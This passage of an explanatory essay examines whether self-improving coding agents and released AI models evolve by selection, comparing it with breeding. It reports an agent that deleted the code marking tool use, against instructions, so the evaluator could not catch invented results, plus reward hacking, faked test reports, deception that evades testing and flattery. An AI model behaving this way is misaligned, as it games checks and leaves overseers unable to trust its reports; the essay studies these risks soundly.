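and its chance of becoming a parent is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, and one that solves 20% has a weight of 0.047. The better agent is therefore about ten times as likely to become a parent. After it has had nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two agents are almost level. The rule favours success but keeps returning to agents that the search has neglected.

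The tasks came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, which contains problems reported in real Python software, and Polyglot, which contains exercises in several programming languages. After 80 iterations, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench. On Polyglot, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

One early success was a better editing tool, which replaced a chosen piece of text instead of overwriting the whole file. Many later agents descended from the agent that introduced it. Other changes made agents attempt a task several times and use a model to pick the best attempt. Some of the gains carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the agent from the SWE-bench run scored 59.5% on that benchmark, against 19.0% for the starting agent. The agent from the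 Polyglot run, which had used o3-mini for its tests, scored 36.8% on Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only slightly above the starting agent's 35.6% with the same model.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
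| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The version without an archive is the closest to a neutral control, because the latest working agent becomes the parent whatever its score. It barely improved on the starting agent, which suggests that rewriting alone does not account for the gains. But it has only one lineage, so a single bad edit handicaps every later agent. A better control would keep the archive and choose parents from it at random, which none of these versions does. There were also few repeat runs. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but one SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000.

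### An agent that removed the evidence

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reported results from tools it had not used, such as claiming that every test had passed. Zhang and colleagues ran their system again, this time scoring agents on how well they prevented this. The agents' code added markers to the record whenever a tool ran. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the evaluator flagged the model as imitating a tool.

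One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the evaluator could no longer detect whether the model had invented results. Another agent reduced the problem without removing that code and scored 1.67, so a search based only on scores would have favoured the worse solution. The agents couldn't see the checking code while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that such gaming was more frequent when agents could see it.

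### Successors

An agent with a high score doesn't necessarily produce descendants that score well. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, therefore judge an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. They divide the number of tasks the clade passed by the number it attempted. Suppose each agent attempts 60 tasks. Agent A solves 30 and its only child solves 18. Agent B solves only 24, but its two children solve 33 and 36. A's clade has passed 48 of 120 tasks, or 40%, and B's has passed 93 of 180, or 52%. The search will usually build on B, although A has the higher score. Chance still plays a part, especially when there are few results.

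This measure was much better than those in earlier systems at predicting how good an agent's later descendants would be. The correlation was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, compared with 0.27 to 0.44 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system called SICA. The final scores differed less. Wang and colleagues' best agent solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks, while the best from the other two systems solved 53.3% and 50%, a lead of two tasks over the runner-up. Wang and colleagues' system also needed less than half the computing time.

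Scores have since risen further. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that the system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) scores 78.3% on a 60-task SWE-bench set and 93.3% on Polyglot. These results use a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the increase doesn't show how much the search has improved.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to an agent that does AI research tasks, such as training models and improving algorithms. The system, AIDE², rewrites this agent and gives every version the same budget. Each version receives one score while it works. AIDE² then grades it on data hidden from the agent, and keeps a rewrite only if its average hidden grade beats the best so far.

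In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. In two further runs, it accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection, including one on weather forecasting.

The agents also became less prone to reward hacking. Srikanth and colleagues had them speed up small pieces of code, then checked whether the code was still faster in a full program. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, although the grade did not measure it. Some decrease was to be expected, because grading on hidden data penalises solutions that do well only on the visible score. The final agent also included a reminder about the hidden data in every prompt for writing code.

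In the main run, the engineers' agent did all the rewriting, so the improved agents did not improve themselves directly. Srikanth and colleagues then gave that job to an agent that AIDE² had discovered. Over three runs each, the discovered agent reached an average grade of 0.780 and the engineers' agent reached 0.782. This is too little evidence to tell which is better at the job, and it does not show that improvement speeds itself up.

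### Evolution, breeding or search?

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's loop as one that "mimics natural selection", and a biologist would recognise much of it. The Darwin Gödel Machine meets Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection. Its agents vary, children inherit most of their parents' code, and some agents have many descendants while others have none, partly because of what their code does. The system also keeps a complete record of which agent came from which.

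One part of the process resembles natural selection. A child agent that can no longer edit code can't produce children of its own, so its line ends regardless of its other abilities. This selection requires no benchmark because it depends directly on the ability to reproduce.

Almost everything else is under outside control. The researchers chose the benchmark in advance, and an agent's score on it doesn't depend on the other agents. A separate program, which the agents can't modify, holds the archive and the rule for choosing parents. Stopping that program stops all the copying. This is artificial selection carried out by a program. Wang and colleagues' clade measure is similar to how dairy farmers judge a bull by his daughters' milk.

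Variation is also far from blind. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a model reads about a failure before it suggests a change. Pelleriti and colleagues measured how much the model's context matters by rerunning, ten times each, the prompts from 36 moments when a search had found a new best program. The models almost never produced the original program again, but the new ones typically recovered 76% of its score, so the breakthroughs were not just rare lucky mutations. Selection still contributed by supplying the earlier programs in the prompts.

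Some features of these systems resemble neither natural evolution nor selective breeding. The Darwin Gödel Machine never deletes a working agent, so the original can still become a parent after 80 iterations. It also lowers an agent's chances of being chosen as a parent each time that agent has a working child. These rules make sense as ways to search a large space of programs without getting stuck. AIDE² is less like a population, because it always rewrites the best agent so far. Its accepted versions form a single line, with the failed rewrites as dead ends, so it is more like one program being revised repeatedly.

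### Agents that rewrite how they improve

The strongest objection to calling all this breeding is that the agents may take over the breeder's work. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a better coding agent is also better at editing itself, but the procedure for choosing what to improve is fixed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too in *Hyperagents*. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that solves tasks and another that rewrites the whole program, including itself.

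They tested it on predicting which research papers a conference would accept and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot. The figures are medians over five runs.

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| The part that writes changes stays fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |

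The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of that gain came from learning the right format. Hyperagents did better than the hand-adapted system, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the Polyglot coding benchmark, they improved about as much as the original Darwin Gödel Machine.

The best evidence that hyperagents learned how to improve comes from a third kind of task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. With its method of making changes held fixed, the original hyperagent produced almost no useful graders in 50 attempts. Hyperagents from the runs on paper and robot tasks did much better, and nearly all the benefit came from the part that writes changes. Hyperagents had learned, for example, to keep a memory of past results and to track performance.

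In *Hyperagents*, the underlying models, the tasks and the evaluation stayed fixed, as did the method for choosing parents in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown unlimited or self-accelerating improvement. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) goes further than these experiments do when it calls hyperagents and an earlier system, Gödel Agent, "fully open-ended" because they can edit their own improvement procedures.

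| System | Can its agents edit the code that solves tasks? | The way changes are written? | The choice of parents? | The evaluation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | In part | No | No |
| AIDE², main run | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hyperagents | Yes | Yes | Only in preliminary tests | No |

Breeding doesn't become natural selection just because the improvement procedure can itself be edited. Plants' genes affect how often their DNA mutates, and a farmer who selects among plants with different mutation rates is still breeding them.

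Letting agents edit a shared rule for choosing parents would matter more. A variant that changed the rule in its own favour would spread even if it solved no tasks, and deleting the benchmark would not stop it. That would be natural selection inside a system designed for breeding. Preliminary tests in *Hyperagents* let agents modify how parents were chosen, in search of a better rule, but the agents did not control the evaluation.

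The Red Queen Gödel Machine comes closest to an evolving evaluation. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), it develops a reviewer agent along with the coding agent. The reviewer gives an early opinion on each Polyglot task, but the full Polyglot test still follows, so the agents influence only part of the feedback.

An agent can also alter an evaluation that nobody meant it to control. One of the scoring scripts in AIDE² crashed on every test case if a single case failed. The final agent included a patch that prevented this. The patch was helpful, but it shows that the agent was not fully isolated from its evaluator. An agent with the same access could in principle have made the scoring worse.

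### What happens without an independent verifier

All these systems need a way to tell good changes from bad ones. *Agentic Evolution*, the Sico Team's survey of roughly 300 papers, found the strongest results where there was a deterministic verifier independent of the system being evaluated. A deterministic verifier, such as a proof checker, always gives the same verdict on the same input. Where systems relied on their own judgement or on a stand-in for the real goal, gains shrank and performance could get worse with repeated rounds.

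Independent tests matter even when the scores are exact. Pelleriti and colleagues took the best programs from runs on contest problems and rescored them on the contest's private tests. Two of the four search systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning they had improved on the public tests at the expense of the private ones. On one problem, one system's changes raised its private rating by 1,606 points. Another system lost 1,610 points on the same problem, although its public score had gone up.

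This limits where the loop can work. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that complex biology, clinical medicine and social science often lack evaluators that are cheap, clear and reliable. A program can check a proof in seconds, but a promising treatment may need years of trials.

The Sico Team concludes that reliable improvement in such fields depends on people helping to decide what to keep. But people can assess only a small fraction of what these systems produce, and their judgement may change over time. The survey also draws on nearly 100 studies from cognitive science, education and labour economics, which suggest that using AI without safeguards can weaken people's ability to evaluate work for themselves, often without their noticing. The effect depends on the task and the tool's design.

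## Do released models evolve in the market?

The Darwin Gödel Machine builds on the coding agents that do best on a test its designers chose. Once models are released, many companies and individual users decide which ones to use, adapt or abandon, each for their own reasons. Some researchers think the combined effect is natural selection.

### From competition to selfishness

Hendrycks gave the fullest version of this argument in his 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. It goes roughly as follows:

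1. AI models differ from one another.
2. New models inherit many of their traits from older ones.
3. Companies and users copy some models and drop others, partly because of those traits.
4. Models therefore meet Lewontin's conditions and evolve by natural selection.
5. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
6. Selfish traits will therefore spread among AI models.

Something can be "selfish" without having feelings. Hendrycks (2024) lists self-preservation, deception and power-seeking in lecture slides as traits that help information propagate. Altruism evolves in animals only under special conditions, such as when it benefits relatives or when others return the favour. Hendrycks doubts those conditions will hold for AI systems far more capable than people.

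Competition between firms creates the selection pressure. According to *AI and Evolution*, a summary of the 2023 paper, businesses that hand more of their work to AI will outperform the rest as AI becomes faster and more reliable than people. Hendrycks, quoted by Boudry and Friederich, predicts that firms and governments will adopt the most effective agents, and that these will tend to be "deceptive, power-seeking" and to "follow weak moral constraints".

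Much of this is a forecast. Turtel makes the stronger claim that natural selection is already shaping AI and "acts independently of our best intentions".

Nobody disputes that models differ. The evidence on inheritance is more complicated.

### What a new model inherits

| Route | What the new model receives | Number of parents |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | All the weights of an existing model, which further training then adjusts | One |
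| Merging | A combination of several models' weights, such as their average | Two or more |
| Distillation | Training data that another model, the "teacher", wrote | One or more teachers |
| Reused code and data | A training recipe, while the weights start from random values | Hard to count |

Fine-tuning is the easiest of these to describe as reproduction. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) defines a model tree, whose root is a pretrained model that nobody has fine-tuned. Every other model in the tree has exactly one parent:

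θ(child) = FT(θ(parent), *D*)

Here θ stands for a model's weights, *D* is the data for one new task, and FT is the fine-tuning process.

Merging doesn't fit this definition, because a merged model has at least two parents. Distillation is even harder to draw on a tree, because a student model can get its starting weights from one family and much of its behaviour from a teacher in another. A trait's family tree may therefore look quite different from that of the weights.

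The definition of a model tree also assumes that no intermediate models are missing, which is often untrue in practice. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, had no information about their ancestry. It proposes inferring descent from the models' weights. A fine-tuned model's weights tend to stay close to its parent's, so models can be grouped into families by the distance between their weights. That distance is the same in both directions, so to tell parent from child the method also uses a relationship between a model's weights and its position in the tree.

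### Siblings that resemble each other more than their parent

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the largest study of inheritance among released models, covering 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. It traces which models were derived from which, then compares the traits of related models using the site's metadata and the "model cards" in which developers describe their work.

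Models from the same family had more traits in common than models from different families. This is good evidence for heredity.

Two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. That would be odd in an organism that reproduces asexually and mutates at random. Suppose a parent has 100 traits and each of its two children changes 10 of them at random. Each child shares 90 traits with the parent, but the children share only about 81 with each other, because each has its own set of changes. If both children instead change the same 10 traits in the same way, they still share 90 with the parent but share all 100 with each other.

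Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutations in models are fast and directed. From parent to child, licences tended to become more permissive, often in breach of the parent's terms. Models also tended to shift from handling many languages to English only, and model cards became shorter and relied more on templates.

None of these trends requires selection. If many developers adapt a multilingual model for English, its children will be English-only even if every model in the population has the same number of children. In the Price equation, this change belongs to the transmission term. To show selection, one would need to know whether English-only models have more descendants than multilingual ones.

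The study's traits include a model's licence and list of languages, which are weak evidence of whether the model deceives people. Two model cards can look alike because they share a template, even when the models behave differently. The study also omits the leading commercial models, because their developers keep the weights private.

### Popularity without merit

Laufer and colleagues found that model families vary widely in size, so some models leave many more descendants than others. Natural selection also requires that the models' own traits help cause this difference. A model may have thousands of descendants because it is good, or because it came out early, had a famous company behind it or appeared at the top of a list.

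Chance alone can make one family of models much larger than another. For example, a site might start with two equally good models, each the founder of a family. Each new developer picks a model at random from all those on the site, including earlier developers' versions, and adds a fine-tuned copy to that model's family. A family that gets ahead by chance is then more likely to gain the next model. By the time the site has 100 models, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely, so one family will have at least 90 of them about one time in five.

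Developers test models before building on them, so it would be surprising if luck alone explained the real families and quality made no difference. The third step of Hendrycks's argument is therefore very plausible, but we can't tell from a family's size which traits made it large.

### Training as development

So far, we have treated whole models as the individuals. An oak grows from an acorn without evolving, and biologists call this growth "development". We can likewise treat gradient descent as the development of a single model, and look for evolution only in the population of finished models.

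Dalla Riva's theory makes this kind of division. One part describes what training rewards in a single model. The other describes competition between lineages of models, and explicitly assumes that the lineages have heredity, variation and selection.

The first part concerns which differences in the world a model must keep track of to predict text well. Let *W* be the state of the world, *C* the text so far, *Y* the next token and *X* whatever the model's internal code records about *W*. The lowest average loss the model can reach is

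*L* = H(*Y* | *C*, *W*) + I(*Y*; *W* | *C*, *X*)

H is the uncertainty that remains even when a model is given the state of the world. I is the extra loss from treating different states as the same.

In Dalla Riva's experiments, the "states of the world" are languages. Suppose a text is equally likely to be in either of two languages, and a particular token follows a certain phrase 90% of the time in one language and 10% of the time in the other. A model that can tell the languages apart has an average loss of 0.33, using natural logarithms. A model that can't tell them apart does best by giving the token a probability of 50%, and its average loss is 0.69, about 0.37 higher before rounding.

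Gradient descent will push a model to learn the difference between the two languages. Competition between lineages will too, if models with lower losses leave more successors. So if all current models can tell the languages apart, a researcher can't infer that selection between models was responsible, because training each one separately would have had the same result.

If we treat training as development, we also have to decide where one individual ends and the next begins. Training and fine-tuning both use gradient descent, so the same algorithm is part of a model's development before release and a source of variation when someone else adapts the released model. It is reasonable to say that a new individual begins when a copy starts to change while the original remains in use, because the two models can then succeed or fail separately.

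The comparison with animals is also imperfect because a fine-tuned model starts with everything its parent learned in training, whereas an animal's offspring inherit very little of what the animal learned.

Dalla Riva tested the theory on small language models, using translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*. He uses the models as laboratory organisms and doesn't present them as a simulation of the market. Whether companies and users reward lower loss or something else would have to be tested separately.

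### The domestication objection

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. The fourth step of his argument requires only the broad sense, which includes breeding, but the fifth is plausible only for blind selection, in which nobody with foresight decides which variants reproduce.

Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich note that house cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. Dogs are a clearer case, because breeders have long favoured obedient ones and killed or refused to breed those that attacked people. Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they leave, yet many breeds have become meek. Hendrycks had set aside the difference between natural and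 artificial selection because it matters little to biological theory. Boudry and Friederich agree that it matters little to the theory, but say it is decisive for predicting whether AI systems will become selfish.

It also doesn't help to call genes, or the information in a model, "selfish" in Dawkins's sense. People like a cocker spaniel's floppy ears, which is a simpler explanation for why its genes get copied than saying that the genes use the ears to manipulate people.

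A "domesticated" AI system, in this sense, can still be dangerous. An army could select AI systems for their ability to kill, just as breeders have selected some dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the outcome depends on what the selectors want, and that most want AI that does as they ask.

One reply is that a clever model could work out what its developers want and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich answer that only a model that was already selfish would have a reason to do so, which makes the argument circular. They add that a truly Darwinian account would need selfishness to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. The charge of circularity is weaker than it looks, because selection doesn't have to create the first example of a trait. If training happened to produce a slightly deceptive model, selection would only have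 to favour it over honest ones. Their second point is stronger, at least for deception that developers can detect.

#### Does the market have a breeder?

No one person controls the market, so companies might together produce models that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich respond with the history of other dangerous technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers want safety, regulators demand it and accidents ruin reputations. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

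They acknowledge that AI has far more uses than a reactor, and so more ways to fail, and that its developers understand its inner workings less well. But breeders didn't understand genetics for most of history either. They sometimes got bad surprises, such as potatoes that turned out to be poisonous, but breeding didn't make their crops ruthless.

The comparison with aviation works best for failures that customers can see and dislike, such as crashes. But a flattering model may please the users it misleads. If users prefer a model that agrees with them, competition could spread that trait even if every developer would rather have an honest model.

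Darwin distinguished "methodical" selection, in which a breeder works towards a goal, from "unconscious" selection, in which people keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. Most market choices seem closer to unconscious selection. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domesticated species return to the wild, similarly counts unintended effects of human propagation as part of domestication. So calling models domesticated doesn't imply that somebody intended all their traits.

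Biologists disagree about what "domestication" means. Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, criticises a new definition that covers any self-sustaining population able to live only in places shaped by people. That definition counts bed bugs as domesticated but not racehorses. Kohl regards domestication as a special case of evolution, not just a matter of where a species lives now. For AI, asking who controls copying and what they select for is more useful than settling which definition is right.

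### The exchange over evolvable AI

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in April 2026. They use the term for systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without that control.

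The division resembles Boudry and Friederich's contrast between domesticated and feral AI, but the two sides disagree about how safe breeding is and how easily it could turn into the other scenario. Boudry replied at length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which quotes the three scientists' objections, and then in a shorter commentary in the journal that had published their paper.

#### Intelligence and control

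Farmers have bred animals and plants for traits such as the taste of milk or the size of a corn stalk, which don't affect how easily farmers can control the animal or plant. Müller and colleagues argue that AI is different because developers select for intelligence, the trait that lets people control other species. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that an organism needn't be clever to be dangerous. For example, the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals far more intelligent than itself.

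Boudry gives chess programs as a counterexample. Over several decades they have become far better at chess than any human, but they are no harder to control. He thinks a drive for self-preservation must come either from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Unlike a chess program, which can only choose moves, an agent may be able to run commands and send messages, so more skill gives it more ways around a restriction, even if it has no general wish to escape. Selection also does not always take thousands of generations. In the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues, it transformed the agents' behaviour in 25 rounds, although it favoured behaviour that the model could already produce. An elaborate new strategy might take much longer. The rabies virus evolved over a very long time in the wild, so it is better evidence of what blind selection can do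 than of what breeding for intelligence does.

#### One breeder or many

Müller and colleagues also object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. Hobbyists, customers and competitors can copy and modify a model once its developer publishes the weights. They write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if the developer selects for docility, a platform may later select for engagement or the ability to evade filters, and adversaries may select for usefulness in attacks.

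Boudry answers that domestication has usually had many breeders. Countless farmers, each making their own decisions, produced medieval crop varieties. He argues that breeders' varied aims make it less likely that all AI will develop in one direction, much as different owners have produced very different dogs. He compares a company that breeds addictive AI for profit to a tobacco company, and blames the people responsible, not blind evolution.

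This argument is persuasive when the selectors want different things, but they may share an incentive, such as spending less, which nearly all of them want. In the arithmetic market, a price on words drove accuracy down to 10%. Thousands of independent buyers could also lower accuracy if they all favoured cheap models and rarely checked the answers, even though none of them selected for errors. Having many selectors would then offer little protection.

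#### Deception and what tests can miss

Müller and colleagues argue that deception in current models makes it harder for people to tell which systems are safe to keep. Boudry replies that models imitate deceptive people because they learned from human text. He also thinks a model's apparent deception serves no interest of the model's own. In any case, developers retrain models that behave this way, so deception should make a model less likely to have successors.

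In their July 2026 answer, Müller and colleagues say that deception combined with the abilities of agents gives AI leverage over people and could help it gain the ability to replicate, whether the deception evolved or came from training. They also point out that developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic once in every 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations will miss it about 90% of the time, but it will happen around 10,000 times in a billion conversations.

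Boudry accepts that developers may have to judge models by their behaviour, but says that breeders have always done the same. That is true, but a breeder's mistake at first affects only one litter, while a company can release a flawed model to millions of people within days. Also, if some models deceive only when nobody is checking, they will pass the tests, and selecting against visible deception will increase their share among the survivors.

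#### How close and how much precaution

Müller and colleagues present the Darwin Gödel Machine as a sign that AI development is moving towards an ecosystem scenario. Boudry objects that people chose its benchmarks, and he seems right. AI systems have already copied themselves onto other computers without authorisation, which is better evidence for urgency. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolvable AI may be "just at the first steps", but argue that the possible collapse of society justifies acting before the evidence is complete.

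Boudry distrusts this precautionary principle because he thinks avoiding a technology also does harm, as with the air pollution deaths that more nuclear power would have prevented. He also thinks feral AI would more likely lead to a long arms race than to human extinction. Defenders have kept computer viruses in check for decades, and he expects well-behaved AI to help hunt down feral AI. Still, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, so the two sides agree more on policy than one would expect from their arguments.

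#### Harm without selfishness

In 2026, Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao published *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous* in the journal *Philosophy of Science*. The title separates the danger of evolutionary AI from selfishness, which Hendrycks had linked. Pilgrim and colleagues list the paper among the works warning that AI could evolve in uncontrolled ways.

The arithmetic market illustrates how that separation is possible. Pilgrim and colleagues say that the agents giving cheap, useless answers resemble Hendrycks's selfish AI, although none was pursuing its own interest. If harm arises this way, showing that domesticated AI has no selfish drives, as Boudry tries to do, isn't enough to show that selection in the market is harmless.

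### Would this be a major transition?

Szathmáry is best known for the idea of major transitions in evolution, which he developed with the biologist John Maynard Smith. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) explains that in such a transition, reproducing entities come to interact so closely that they form larger wholes, which themselves reproduce and evolve. For example, single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms. According to Open Forum, there have been seven or eight such transitions in nearly four billion years.

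Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI could bring about another major transition, in which AI replaces or dominates humans. Open Forum describes some similarities between current AI and past transitions. Systems are becoming more complex, new training methods reorganise how they process information, and teams of agents make it less clear what counts as a single AI. But it notes that such changes also happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they aren't yet evidence of a major transition.

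Whether AI could qualify as a major evolutionary transition depends partly on the definition. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes transitions that change how information is stored and transmitted from those that also create a new, higher-level unit of selection. Language models, like writing, might count as the first kind, but the second kind has much stricter requirements.

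Researchers have suggested that humans and AI could become a single evolutionary individual. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists social influence, feedback loops and growing dependence on AI as early signs. For this to happen, particular combinations of humans and AI would have to reproduce together, and some would have to leave more descendants than others. Dependence alone doesn't meet these conditions, because people can switch models and their children don't inherit the one they used.

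### Do models have their traits because of selection?

The evidence supports the claim that released models meet Lewontin's minimal conditions. Models differ, those in the same family resemble each other, and some have far more descendants than others, very probably in part because they are better. But this doesn't show that selection explains models' current traits, because almost any population under selection also changes for other reasons, and developers deliberately change every new model.

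Flattery, for example, could have arisen in today's models in three ways. Pilgrim and colleagues cite research showing that optimising a model for human approval can make it flatter people at the expense of accuracy, which could happen in a single training run. Users might also abandon blunter models, so that developers build on the flattering ones. Or a developer might ask for a warmer tone.

Trends over time don't separate these explanations. Suppose researchers measure how often four released models agree with a user's false claim.

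| Model | Agrees with false claims | Successors | Each successor agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0 | – |
| B | 30% | 1 | 20% |
| C | 40% | 1 | 30% |
| D | 50% | 2 | 40% |

In this invented example, the market favours flattery: more flattering models have more successors, which makes the selection term in the Price equation +7.5 percentage points. But developers train each successor to flatter less than its parent, which contributes −10 points, so average flattery falls from 35% to 32.5%. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the market was selecting for honesty.

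Boudry makes a similar inference when he cites rising scores on alignment tests as "domestication working as advertised". The scores may well be rising because developers are getting better at training, but they can't show whether users' choices help or hinder alignment.

A convincing study would need family trees that include merged and distilled models, as well as versions that companies tested but never released, because leaving those out would hide much of the selection. It would also have to give parents, successors and abandoned versions the same behavioural tests, and count how many successors each model left over the same period. Researchers could then calculate how much of the change in behaviour came from some models leaving more successors than others, and how much came from changes made during training.

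Researchers would also need to separate a trait from other reasons for a model's success. A flattering model, for example, may be popular because it is cheap. They could make several versions of one model that differ only in how much they flatter, assign them to users at random under the same name and price, and record which versions people keep using. To find out whether flattery affects descent, they would have to track which versions developers build on. A website that hosts models could run a related experiment by listing them in random order and tracking which ones people adapt.

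Few companies make leading models, and each has released few generations, so chance could have a large effect. Open models offer many more lineages. A neutral simulation could keep their release dates and the changes developers made, but assign each new model a parent at random from those available at the time. Selection would be a good explanation if a trait became much more common in the real population than in nearly all the simulations, and the experiments with users also showed that the trait itself makes people more likely to keep or copy a model.

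Rana and Singh propose that regulators assess whether the system around a model contains a working evolutionary process. Such an assessment could show that selection is possible, but regulators would need records of descent and behaviour to determine what selection had done.

Even a large selection term could come from either natural selection or breeding, so researchers would also need to know what the selectors were trying to achieve. If a company chose the most flattering version because its managers wanted flattery, the trait is a product of breeding. If its managers wanted accuracy, but flattery spread anyway because users stayed longer with flattering models, the case for natural selection would be much stronger.

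## What open-ended means and whether any AI system qualifies

Natural selection can go on for a very long time without producing much that is new, so the claim of endless novelty needs a separate test. Researchers disagree about what that test should measure. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) finds no full consensus even on a definition of open-ended evolution. The two most relevant approaches here are counting the innovations that last and checking whether an observer keeps learning from what the system produces.

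### Counting innovations that last

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard introduced "evolutionary activity" statistics in 1992. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) uses a version in which researchers first decide what to count as a component, such as a genotype in a simulation or a family of species in the fossil record. Each component has a counter that goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. Suppose three genotypes are alive at step 100, having first appeared at steps 40, 70 and 90. Their counters stand at 60, 30 and 10. The diversity is the number of genotypes, 3, and the mean activity is the average of their counters, about 33.

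Age alone doesn't show that a genotype is well adapted. In a simulation without mutation, a single genotype may fill the population forever, and its counter will rise at every step however badly adapted it is. Bedau and colleagues therefore run a control alongside the simulation, called a "neutral shadow", which copies the timing of the simulation's births and deaths. They then subtract the shadow's mean activity from the simulation's. Without mutation, both counters rise at the same rate, so the difference is zero.

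The shadow also sets the threshold for "new activity", which measures how much adaptive innovation is entering the system. The measure counts only components that have just lasted long enough to make chance a poor explanation for their survival. In one run of Echo, a simulation whose agents fight, trade and mate, that threshold was an activity of about 210,000.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
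|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Every neutral shadow |
| 2. Bounded | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo, at moderate mutation rates and with frequent interaction |
| 3. Unbounded | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

Only class 3 counts as open-ended, and it requires diversity to keep growing at least in proportion to time. A system whose diversity grew with the logarithm of time would therefore count as bounded, even though its diversity would never stop growing.

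The fossil record is the benchmark, but it has its own problems. Bedau and colleagues use no neutral shadow for it, because they assume that any family that left fossils was well adapted. Recent fossils are also easier to find than old ones. Standish adds in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* that some of the growth in diversity may come from the break-up of the continents. If the number of species on a landmass grows with its area to the power 0.3, splitting one continent into six isolated and equal parts multiplies the total by 6^0.7, or about 3.5. This rough calculation shows that diversity can rise for reasons unrelated to how inventive evolution is.

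The method's main weakness is that someone must choose the components before counting them. A researcher who counts genotypes might miss that groups of creatures have started to reproduce as units. *TerraLingua* makes the same criticism of most definitions of open-endedness, because the most important novelty may be of a kind nobody thought to list. Bedau and colleagues argue, however, that a major innovation at one level usually shows up at others. The arrival of multicellular life, for example, would have shown up in a count of cell types.

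### Staying new and learnable to an observer

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended if the series of things it produces, called artifacts, is both novel and learnable to an observer. The observer sees the first *t* artifacts and tries to predict later ones. The series is novel if, for any fixed *t* and any later artifact, there is another further ahead with a higher expected prediction error. It is learnable if the expected error on any given artifact falls as *t* increases. The definition does not mention populations or survival.

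The invented errors below meet both conditions.

| Artifacts seen so far | Error on artifact 40 | Error on artifact 50 | Error on artifact 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 20 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 30 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

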